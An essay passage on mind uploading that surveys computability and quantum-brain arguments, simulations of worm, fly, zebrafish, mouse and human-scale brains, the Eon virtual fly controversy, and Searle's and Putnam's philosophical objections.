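In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir state the bold thesis more carefully, as the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. Piccinini objects that if physical quantities are continuous, most of their exact values have infinitely many digits with no rule for generating them, and no Turing machine can take such a number as input. Copeland and Shagrir agree that this defeats a bold thesis about exact values, but it does not affect their version, because a machine can approximate the values to any accuracy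 required. An upload needs only the approximate version, because a brain is noisy and no neuron could depend on the thousandth decimal place of a voltage.

The same consideration weakens an argument by the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* cites. She showed that an idealized neural network whose connection strengths are arbitrary real numbers could compute functions that no Turing machine can. But the network gets its extra power from the unlimited digits in those strengths. The strength of a real synapse fluctuates with a small number of molecules, so it could hardly store more than the first few digits.

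Copeland and Shagrir discuss two other challenges to the bold thesis. The first is a hypothetical pair of machines near a rotating black hole, one of which computes forever while the other receives the answer within an hour. The second is true randomness, because Alonzo Church showed in 1940 that no Turing machine can generate an infinite, genuinely random sequence. However, a human life contains only finitely many events, and a computer that needs random numbers can take them from a physical source.

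There is also a "super-bold" thesis that a Turing machine could answer every question about a system's behaviour, including questions about its whole future. An upload doesn't require anything this strong, because a program might simulate a person correctly at every moment even if no general procedure could establish whether that person would ever, given unlimited time, think a particular thought.

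Copeland and Shagrir conclude that all three theses are open empirical hypotheses. Defenders of uploads therefore cannot appeal to a theorem, but none of these challenges from critics rests on anything neuroscientists have measured in a brain.

### Chaos and noise

If the brain is chaotic, small errors in a model of it grow exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that they doubled every 10 milliseconds. A scan a thousand times more precise would keep the model accurate for only another 100 milliseconds, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

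Seth counts chaos among the things that Turing machines cannot compute exactly. For the kinds of equations that modellers use, however, a program can calculate a chaotic system's state at any later time to any accuracy, if it has enough digits of the starting state and keeps enough digits during the calculation. The obstacle for a brain is measurement, because no scanner could record its starting state that precisely.

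Noise makes the exact future of a brain even harder to predict. If a synapse releases transmitter on a random 30% of spikes, a program can use random numbers to reproduce that rate, but the releases will not occur on the same spikes. Seth accepts that digital computers can approximate random processes in this way, matching the distribution of outcomes but not the particular outcomes.

The original brain would not repeat itself exactly either. If someone could return a person to almost the same state and ask the same question, slightly different molecular motions would lead to different spikes and perhaps different words. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard allows for this, since it requires only that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

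A model can reproduce a system's general patterns without predicting each event. Climate models, for example, cannot predict whether it will rain in Oxford on a given day thirty years from now, but they can estimate how often it will rain there in winter. A person is much more specific than a climate, since people keep their memories, skills and attachments for decades. These traits survive constant molecular noise, which is a good reason to think an approximate model could preserve them, though it doesn't show how close the approximation has to be.

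An upload has to give each response the right probability in the circumstances, including the state of the body and what has happened recently. Matching the average is not enough. Suppose someone drinks coffee on seven mornings out of ten and tea whenever she feels ill. A model that chose coffee at random 70% of the time would match her average, but it would often choose coffee when she was ill. The model must therefore include the chemical processes that carry information about these circumstances, while a random-number generator can stand in for fluctuations that carry none.

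### The Penrose–Hameroff proposal

The best-known argument that brains do something uncomputable comes from the physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can still see that such a statement is true, so their insight cannot come from following rules. Critics commonly reply that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent. If a mathematician's thinking followed some enormous set of rules, she would have no way to check that those rules were consistent, and mathematicians do make mistakes. Copeland and Shagrir call Penrose's conjecture highly controversial.

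Penrose also needed an uncomputable physical process. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. He proposed that superpositions collapse through a process connected with gravity, which he called objective reduction, and that no Turing machine can compute how they collapse. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, the protein tubes that help give neurons their shape.

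Contact with surrounding molecules destroys superpositions through decoherence, after which the system behaves for practical purposes like a classical one. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* reports, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that decoherence in the brain takes between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neural events take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer. If Tegmark is right, any superposition disappears long before it could affect a neural event.

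Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski disputed the calculation in 2002. A 2025 review by Wiest and Puniani presents experimental evidence of quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (September 2026) calls these claims contested and still treats the view that the brain is classical as mainstream.

Even conclusive evidence of quantum effects in microtubules would leave most of the proposal unproven. The effects would also have to last long enough to influence when neurons fire, and they would have to involve uncomputable physics. Standard quantum mechanics is computable, because an ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, given enough time and memory.

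Simulating a brain could still require too much computation to be practical. Describing 50 two-state particles in a joint superposition generally takes 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about 10¹⁵, and each additional particle doubles the total. For 300 particles, the total exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. If thinking relied on large, long-lived superpositions, an upload on conventional hardware would be impossible in practice, whether or not Penrose was right about computability.

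### Does the brain have a software level?

An upload also needs scale separation, so that its model can leave out the finest details. Computers have it by design. When a program executes the command *c* = *a* + *b*, the value of *c* depends on *a* and *b*, not on the behaviour of individual electrons in the transistors. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) turns this feature into a mathematical test for any system, including a brain.

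They start with a detailed description *X* and a coarser one, *Z*, which groups many detailed states together. For example, *X* might include every molecule in a piece of brain tissue and *Z* only the spikes. The coarse level is *informationally closed* if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation holds when someone who knows the history of the spikes could not predict later spikes any better by also knowing about the molecules. *Causal closure* is the corresponding idea for interventions: acting on the coarse variables is enough to control what happens at the coarse level. Rosas and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, the two kinds of closure are equivalent. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across several sciences, gives the example of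 a programmer who reliably controls a computer's hardware by changing the code, without knowing the path of any electron.

The past matters because present spiking alone doesn't determine what a neuron does next. Suppose two integrate-and-fire neurons are silent, one a millivolt below threshold and the other at rest. If both receive the same small input, only the first will fire. But someone who knew all their past spikes and inputs could work out both voltages. A hidden variable, such as a cell's energy supply, breaks closure only to the extent that it carries information that this history doesn't.

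Rosas and colleagues found software-like levels in several mathematical models, including neural networks that store and retrieve memories. These results come from models, not brain recordings, so whether the brain itself runs anything like software remains an empirical question. Seth, one of the co-authors, suspects that closure may be partly or wholly absent in biological systems.

Strict closure almost certainly fails in the brain. If molecular motion affects whether a synapse releases transmitter, then knowing about the molecules would improve a prediction of the next spike. This need not harm an upload if the molecules contribute only noise, because a program can replace them with random draws and still produce typical behaviour. The failure matters when the omitted level has a memory or structure of its own, for example if a slowly accumulating chemical made the whole brain tired.

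### McLean's case against brain software

In *Is the mind a program?*, Euan McLean argues that the brain has no usable software level. He disputes the claim that a computer on Earth could run a simplified brain simulation in real time and produce the same experience as the original brain. He says this would require an abstraction that is simple enough to run, causally closed, and complete enough to encode every detail of the experience. Causal closure doesn't guarantee completeness, because a model of the brain's spikes might predict all later spikes and still omit something experience depends on.

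McLean's first argument is evolutionary. Engineers separate software from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines, but a brain only has to run one mind. Separation also wastes energy. He says neuromorphic computers, whose circuits are built more like neurons, can be 10,000 times more energy-efficient than ordinary processors. Natural selection also builds by modifying what already exists, so each new function becomes entangled with the old ones.

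Rosas and colleagues mention an opposing evolutionary argument. To survive, an organism has to control itself and its surroundings, and large-scale properties are much easier to control than small-scale ones. For example, it is easy to heat a glass of water but almost impossible to steer one molecule in it. Selection might therefore favour brains whose large-scale activity does not depend on every molecular detail. Neither argument settles how separate the two scales became as brains evolved, though both are compatible with a brain that is messy but robust.

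McLean's second argument is about biochemistry. He draws on work by the philosopher Rosa Cao and counts four ways changes in ATP, the cell's fuel, could affect neural firing. ATP also breaks down into adenosine, which seems to be a main cause of sleepiness, so ATP affects experience too. A modeller who includes ATP must then consider whatever affects ATP, such as temperature and ion channels, so the program keeps growing.

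Readers of the essay replied that even if a mechanism could matter, it may not play a major role. A simulation that leaves out fluctuations in ATP might only lose a source of error, or the brain might have enough redundancy to compute much the same functions without them. McLean conceded that the case for any single mechanism is weak, but argued that with so many candidates, at least one probably matters.

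McLean may well be right about that, but it isn't enough to establish his conclusion. Suppose there are 20 candidate mechanisms, each with an independent 10% chance of mattering. The chance that at least one matters is 88%, but the expected number is only two, and modellers could add two. McLean would reply that each addition brings in further dependencies. That is true only if those dependencies also carry information that a model cannot average over. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures imply that adding metabolite concentrations to a detailed electrical model multiplies the processing required by about a thousand. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the increase needed to track single molecules.

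Another reader objected that an imperfect copy of a brain might still be conscious. McLean agreed that his argument concerned only whether an emulation would have the *same* experience as the original. Another reader suggested that a simulation might differ from the original person no more than severe lack of sleep changes that person. Such an upload would not meet McLean's standard, but few people would deny that a very tired person is conscious.

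### Mortal computation

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced the idea of mortal computation in 2022. Ordinary software is "immortal" because it can outlast any one machine, since the same program gives the same results on another. This reliability takes energy, because the hardware must continually correct errors to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0. A mortal computation saves that energy by exploiting the quirks of one device, so it ends when that device stops working.

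Seth uses the idea to argue against uploads. He says that brains use too little energy to be running immortal computations, so if they compute at all, their computations are probably inseparable from their tissue. He finds the argument provocative because it starts by assuming that the brain computes.

Seth also describes a case of this kind of dependence in electronics. Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary procedure to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. A copy of such a circuit made from its logic diagram alone would not have worked.

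But an engineer who also measured the layout, voltages and temperature could still have simulated the circuit on an ordinary computer, although the simulation would have used more energy than the chip and might have been much slower. For uploads, the example matters mainly for scanning. If each neuron relies on its own quirks, the scan has to record them, because a wiring map combined with standard values for each cell type will not be enough.

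Seth acknowledges that a Turing machine might simulate a mortal computation, but replies that the simulation would be a different computation and that nobody could guarantee it to be exact. This inexactness is no worse than what chaos and noise already impose. Improving the accuracy would not address his point that the computer is performing a different computation, even when it gets the right answer.

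### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru accept that the brain computes but deny that it does so the way a digital computer does. Milinkovic's essay *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (Research in Estonia, 2026) sums up the view as "the algorithm is the substrate" and gives biological computation three defining properties. It is *hybrid*, because discrete events such as spikes interact with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. It is *scale-inseparable*, because causes operate across ion channels, dendrites, circuits and the whole brain at once, with no clean boundary between algorithm and machinery. It is also *metabolically grounded*, because a limited energy supply shapes what the brain can represent and how it learns.

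The theory does not restrict consciousness to living tissue. A new kind of machine might be conscious if its computation were organized in the same way as a brain's. An upload on a conventional computer would not be conscious, even if it behaved like the original.

None of the three properties makes the brain's activity impossible to calculate. Even the integrate-and-fire model is hybrid, since its voltage changes continuously until a discrete spike resets it. A modeller can represent interactions across scales by including the scales involved, though this takes more computation, and can add variables for energy. Milinkovic objects that conventional computers "simulate functions", whereas brains compute in physical time, through real ion flows and fields. This objection would apply even to a program that calculated every ion flow correctly.

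The theory also needs a reason to think that consciousness depends on these properties. Dror and colleagues note that Milinkovic and Aru appeal to features of experience such as its unity and its coherence over time. They find that this does not yet establish why hybrid dynamics or metabolism should be part of what consciousness is, since they might just be how animals happen to produce it. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) repeats a question from the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who asks why this should be true of consciousness when it isn't true of so many other things the body does, such as motor control. The neurons that move an arm also combine spikes with continuous chemistry and run on limited energy, so these properties alone cannot explain why only some neural activity is conscious.

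## How far brains have been simulated so far

Nobody has yet accurately emulated the whole brain of any animal, but researchers have built working models of several nervous systems. The largest has as many neurons as a human brain. The models vary widely in how much their makers measured rather than assumed.

| Model | Size | Wiring | Neuron model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm: BAAIWorm (2024) | 136 neurons | Measured, with fitted synapses | Detailed compartments |
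| Zebrafish eye-control circuit (2024) | 3,000 neurons, 75,000 synapses | Measured in one fish | Firing rates |
| Fruit fly brain: Shiu and colleagues (2024) | 140,000 neurons, 50 million synapses | Measured in one fly | Integrate-and-fire |
| Mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer (2025) | 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses | Generated from data on many mice | Detailed compartments |
| Human brain: Fudan University (2024) | 86 billion neurons, about 50 trillion synapses | Estimated from an MRI scan | Simple spiking units |

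### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of work in which they traced neurons by hand on printed micrographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Forty years later, no model does everything the worm does.

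One reason is that researchers have little data on how individual neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues note that electrode recordings exist for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels. Electrodes can record from only one or a few cells at a time, and the worm must be dissected and held still. Most of the neurons also seem to signal through smooth changes in voltage instead of spikes, so modellers cannot simply use the standard equations for spiking neurons.

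Many signals between the worm's neurons bypass the wiring. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons with light while imaging the rest of the worm's head, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because neurons also release signalling molecules outside their synapses. Many of these molecules are neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Researchers have identified 461 pairs of neuropeptides and matching receptors, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that includes them.

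White's team built the 1986 diagram from sections of three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male, so it does not describe any one worm. Later work found that as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. A model built from the diagram might represent the species fairly well, but it could not emulate an individual worm.

OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, set out to simulate a whole worm from its ion channels up. Where measurements were missing, the team estimated values from related channels in other species. Its virtual worm can crawl, but signals pass only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm cannot respond to what it touches.

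BAAIWorm added feedback from the body and its surroundings to the brain. Its makers checked five of the model's neurons against electrode recordings and set the parameters of the others by functional group. They then used an optimization program to adjust the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do.

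The team scored the network by calculating how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons was correlated in the model and comparing the results with those from real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so the correlations typically differed by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is a loose match. Because the program had adjusted the synapses to reproduce this kind of activity, the score does not show that the model could predict anything new.

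Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the worms' wiring. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Judging by how the error shrank as they added data, they would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms to predict about two minutes. Such a network would still be a simulation of the worm, not an emulation.

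### Zebrafish larvae

A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent brain, so microscopes can record most of it at once. Its complete wiring diagram was still unfinished when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report, but Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) had mapped part of the brainstem that controls the eyes. They modeled this circuit by setting the strength of each connection from its synapse count and reducing each neuron to a single firing rate. For this one circuit, the wiring and such simple neurons were enough to correctly predict how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 fish.

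Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single larva for about two hours while it responded to flashes and moving patterns. They are also mapping the same brain's wiring, which would let modellers test whether an animal's wiring predicts its own activity. Researchers can rarely do this. But the recording captured only about one image per second, far too slow to pick out individual spikes.

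### The fruit fly

The FlyWire consortium completed the wiring diagram of an adult female fly's brain in October 2024. The diagram has 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synaptic connections, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published in March 2026. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the diagram into a working model, also in 2024. Software inferred each neuron's transmitter from the microscope images, and the transmitter determined whether the neuron excited or inhibited others.

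The model leaves out dendritic computation, the variety of ion channels, hormones and learning, among other things, according to *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) by Eon Systems, a company that builds on the model. It also largely leaves out hunger, arousal and recent experience, all of which change how a real fly responds to the same stimulus.

Shiu's team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and saw which other neurons responded. This identified neurons that respond to tastes in real flies and that the flies need to start feeding. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that the activity matched recordings from flies reasonably well. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The model had no body,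 so that figure can at most apply to neurons that control movement.

These results are the best evidence so far that wiring alone carries a lot of information about what a brain does. They concern feeding and grooming, where a taste or a touch leads fairly directly to a movement. Behaviour that depends more on memory or internal state would be a harder test.

The model's wiring comes from one fly, but Shiu's team compared the model with other flies. Even genetically identical flies differ in stable habits, such as consistently turning left or right. Researchers could test whether a model emulates an individual by measuring such a habit in one fly, mapping that fly's brain, and checking whether a model built from the map turns the same way, but nobody has reported doing this.

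### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom off dust, and ate. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviours. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that the emulation had over 125,000 neurons, while Eon Systems later said about 140,000. Shiu worked on the project and owns shares in the company. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose this interest in their report, which he co-wrote.

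Eon connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints. The program repeats the same cycle every 15 milliseconds:

1. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. Activity spreads through the brain model.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body.
4. Separate controllers turn those signals into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

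Eon Systems used only a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons in a real fly, and its team set by hand how strongly each should affect the body. The walking controllers had already been trained to imitate real flies. The video also shows activity in the visual system, but the company says this has little influence on what the simulated fly does.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the brain model therefore only selects from a few ready-made behaviours. In a real fly, the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, coordinates the leg movements, but Eon did not simulate it. The essay argues that a short script could replace the brain model and produce much the same video: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

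Because of this objection, the video is not evidence of an upload. The activity inside the brain model may still be correct, but the video cannot show whether it is. Eon could learn more by scrambling the wiring and rerunning the demonstration. If the fly behaved just as well, the connectome would be contributing very little.

Andregg replied to critics that uploading comes in levels. The essay counters that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon used it. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and success criteria. Eon's own account is much more modest than its publicity, and says the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

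With a newer connectome, modellers could remove one of these shortcuts by having simulated neurons coordinate the legs instead of relying on trained controllers. The connectome covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, and *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) puts it at about 166,700 neurons.

So far, the release has attracted more attention for stunts in which a "fly brain" plays video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports on a search for the code behind these stunts, which found that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration (Beat Saber is a rhythm game) said that it was overtrained on one track, failed on others and made little use of vision.

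### Mouse cortex and human-sized models

Models of mammalian brains are much larger but rely on far fewer measurements. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005, and in 2015 his team published a model of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 detailed neurons and 37 million synapses. The team had no wiring diagram of the tissue, so a program generated the connections from the shapes of the cells and statistics about how they connect.

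Markram said in 2009 that a human brain could be built within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which he initially led, began in 2013. Hundreds of neuroscientists criticized its aims and management in an open letter the following year, and the project shifted towards building research tools. It ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain.

The Allen Institute describes a model of one column of the mouse visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. In November 2025, a team of Japanese and American researchers presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, run on the Fugaku supercomputer. They had to combine data from many animals because nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex. The largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed so far is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole brain, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

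The human-sized simulation from Fudan University used 14,000 graphics processors and ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to simulate. Schons explains that the researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Such a scan is far too coarse to show single cells. To make the model fit on the machine, they gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the number in a real brain.

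This model has as many neurons as a human brain and started from a scan of a particular person, but it does not emulate that person's brain. Memories depend on which neurons connect and how strongly, and an MRI scan does not record that. A programmer could reach the same neuron count by connecting 86 billion simple neurons at random, and the network would contain nobody's memories. The fly model has about 600,000 times fewer neurons, but it comes much closer to emulation because its connections correspond to ones that researchers found in an actual brain.

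The human-scale runs show that existing computers can hold and update enormous numbers of simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues call these runs feasibility tests, which seems fair.

### What is holding emulation back

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to simulating brains is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Missing measurements are enough to explain why current models fall short, without supposing that brains do something digital computers cannot calculate. But the models are still too crude to rule that out.

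Nobody has recorded at least 95% of the neurons in any animal's brain at single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about 80% of the neurons in zebrafish larvae and 50% in *C. elegans*. Most of these recordings last minutes or hours and capture 1 to 30 images per second, whereas some fly neurons can fire more than 200 times per second. In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons at once, or roughly 1% of the brain.

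Mapping a brain's structure is easier to scale up than recording its activity, because researchers can image preserved tissue for years, while a living brain moves, scatters light and has to be kept healthy. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains at single-neuron resolution to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Builders of a human upload would therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from rules first worked out in small animals.

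The cost of mapping has fallen quickly. The original worm diagram cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, compared with about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Zanichelli and colleagues project that the cost will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030. At $1 per neuron, a map of the human brain would still cost about $86 billion. The largest human sample mapped so far is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of a whole human brain would take up between 1 billion and 1.4 billion terabytes.

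The cost and time needed to map a mouse brain depend heavily on automation. According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading, and take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks that about five years and $100 million could be enough. He points to a gel that swells tissue so that light microscopes can resolve its connections, protein labels that give neurons different colours, and Google's neuron-tracing system, PATHFINDER.

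Schons says that PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of around 440 cubic millimetres would take about 6.5 million hours. Roughly 150 such systems would have to run day and night to finish in five years. That seems achievable, but nobody has yet run the combined method on a whole mouse brain.

Computing is a smaller obstacle. A mouse-scale model needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which a handful of leading graphics processors could provide at 288 gigabytes each, though they would also have to exchange signals fast enough.

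Zanichelli and colleagues think emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. They estimate that a mouse project would cost over $1 billion and a human one over $10 billion, with the human project starting in about a decade or later. The Allen Institute estimates that a fly or zebrafish emulation is three to eight years away, but this forecast is not independent, because Zanichelli's coauthor Arkhipov works there.

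Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) calls this ambitious, "to put it generously". Schons's optimistic schedule allows five years for the wiring alone, so Eon's target looks unrealistic.

### Why these results do not bear on experience

Researchers test brain simulations by checking which neurons respond, how their activity is correlated and how the simulated body moves. None of these tests measures experience. Computational functionalists and biological naturalists can expect the same scores from an accurate model, so a better score would not favour either view.

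It is also disputed whether worms and flies have experiences, so even a perfect model of one might have no experience to reproduce. People do have experiences, but no simulation as large as a human brain reproduces the organization of any particular person's brain.

Mineault states flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Nothing in the demonstrations suggests that they are, and the missing links between sensation and movement are a good reason to reject the claim that anyone has uploaded a fly. But those missing links do not settle whether an accurate emulation of a fly would feel anything.

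## Whether a simulated brain is only a description of a brain

An accurate upload would still be a program that calculates what a brain would do, and calculating a process does not usually make it happen. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) quotes the standard illustration, which the philosopher John Searle gave in 1980: nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down houses or a simulated rainstorm to soak anyone. Critics of uploading say the same about a simulated brain, which might predict exactly when the original would cry out in pain without feeling any pain itself.

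### Storms and calculators

*The Abstraction Fallacy* adds the example of photosynthesis. A graphics processor could calculate every step by which a leaf turns sunlight, water and carbon dioxide into sugar, but it would not make any glucose.

Some simulations do produce the real thing, though. When someone enters 7 + 5 into a program that simulates a pocket calculator down to its circuits, the program really adds the numbers and shows 12. A program that simulates a chess player really plays chess and can beat a human opponent.

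Anything that reliably works out the right sums is adding, whatever it is made of, but rain has to consist of water. So neither analogy helps until we know whether consciousness is more like adding or more like rain, which is what functionalists and their critics disagree about.

Calling something a simulation also doesn't settle whether it is only a description. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* points out that the word only describes how observers interpret a machine's states. The machine may have other properties too. For example, a full-size wooden model of a chair represents a chair, but people can also sit on it.

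An upload would only calculate some of the things a brain does, such as burning sugar and releasing hormones. But if it were connected to a camera and a robot arm, it could actually recognize faces, remember appointments and steer the arm, whereas a simulated stomach could never digest real food. This is a good reason to think an upload could be intelligent, just as a simulated calculator can really add. It doesn't show that the upload would have experiences, because someone can agree that it steers the arm and still think it feels nothing.

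Seth replies to the calculator example that a simulation is guaranteed to be a real instance of what it simulates only if computation is sufficient for it. Computation is sufficient for adding, but a functionalist can't use the calculator to prove that it is also sufficient for consciousness. Adding detail to the simulation would not help, since even a storm model that tracked every droplet would not make anything wet. But the storm analogy has the same weakness as the calculator example, because it supports the critic only if computation is not sufficient for consciousness.

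Defenders of uploads sometimes reply that a simulated storm would be wet for a simulated person standing in it. Seth objects that this assumes the simulated person can feel. The program would update the numbers for the person's skin, nerves and brain, but whether anyone would feel the rain is still the question. The reply does expose a flaw in the critics' comparison of simulated brains to simulated storms. They point out that nobody outside the computer gets wet, but that doesn't show that a simulated person feels nothing, because nobody else can feel a human's headache either.

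### The Chinese Room

Searle's 1980 paper, *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, also contains his best-known argument. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back other characters, which are good answers to the questions. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics of uploading extend this conclusion to conscious experience.

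Of the replies that Searle discussed, the brain simulator reply comes closest to describing an upload. It concerns a program that reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads and answers a question, instead of following rules about Chinese characters. According to this reply, if we deny that the program understands Chinese, we would have to deny that she does.

Searle answered by giving the man a huge system of water pipes in place of the rule book, with each connection corresponding to a synapse. The man follows a program that tells him which valves to open and close, and the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argued that the two together don't understand it either, because the man could memorize the system and work the valves in his imagination and still not understand Chinese.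 According to Searle, the simulation copies the pattern of neuron firing but leaves out the brain's causal power to produce mental states.

The man's ignorance of Chinese is little evidence that the whole system doesn't understand it. The Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though none of her neurons does. The man only does the job of the physical forces that make one neuron affect the next, so there is no reason to expect him to understand what the whole system understands. This is still true if he memorizes the pipes. If he ran her whole brain in his head, the Chinese answers might describe a childhood in Chengdu that he had never heard of. Someone other than the man might understand those answers, even if he said in English that he didn't.

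The scale of the task also makes our intuitions unreliable. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons fired only once a second, and the man needed one second to process each spike, he would take about 2,700 years to reproduce one second of thought.

None of this is a reason to think that the pipes *do* understand. Searle may be right that brains have a causal power that the pattern of firing lacks. But he never identified that power, and if it consists in how neurons affect one another, a suitable set of pipes would have it too.

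As Bishop and Nasuto emphasize, Searle allowed that a machine could think if it had internal causal powers equivalent to a brain's. He denied that running a program could supply them. An upload with a robot body would not have satisfied him either. He answered a separate proposal to connect the program to cameras and limbs by saying that a camera just sends in more symbols for the man in the Chinese room to look up. He also thought that anyone who asks for a body tacitly admits that manipulating symbols is not enough.

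### Putnam's rock

The Chinese Room argument assumes that there is a fact about which program a system is running. Another objection is that there is no such fact until someone interprets the system. If that were true, computational functionalism would be false, because whether a person is in pain can't depend on how someone else describes them.

Hilary Putnam, who helped found the computational view of the mind in the 1960s, later turned against it and developed this objection in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that any ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple type. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is always warming, cooling or losing atoms, so its exact physical state is never the same twice. We can call its states over four seconds *r₁*, *r₂*, *r₃* and *r₄*, and define "A" as "*r₁* or *r₃*" and "B" as "*r₂* or *r₄*". Under this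 definition, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, as the program requires.

The same method works for any sequence of states, including those an upload passes through while it thinks about breakfast. If going through those states were enough for consciousness, the rock would consciously have that thought and every other thought an upload could have.

David Chalmers replied that the rock isn't running the program, because a program also specifies what *would* happen if the inputs or the starting state were different. Putnam's labels describe only what the rock happened to do during those four seconds. To implement a program, in Chalmers's sense, a system needs physical states that make the right transitions under all the inputs the program covers. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* includes the same condition in its definition to exclude labels that someone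 has derived from a single run after it happened.

Chalmers saw that very simple programs would still be too easy to implement. An object with a reliable clock and a dial would count as running any program that has no inputs. He therefore required the states to have parts. An upload's state includes a value for every neuron. Each value must correspond to a separate part of the machine, and those parts must affect one another as the program specifies. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible joint states, and the machine has to make the right transition from every one. For 86 billion such neurons, the number of joint states would have about 26 billion digits, and no rock comes close to making the right transition from all of them.

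A computer running an upload could implement the upload's program, but a film of the computer's memory could not. The memory holds each simulated neuron's voltage in its own place, and if an engineer changed one of these values, the values for connected neurons would change in the steps that followed. The film would show the same sequence, but altering one frame would not affect the next. A separate objection, based on some theories, concerns the physical layout of the chip itself.

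One problem for Chalmers's reply is whether removing idle parts from a conscious upload could make it unconscious. Suppose someone runs an upload for a minute, notes which parts of the machine stayed idle, removes them, and runs the same minute again. The remaining parts go through exactly the same changes. But the trimmed machine could no longer respond properly to different inputs, so by Chalmers's standard it does not implement the program.

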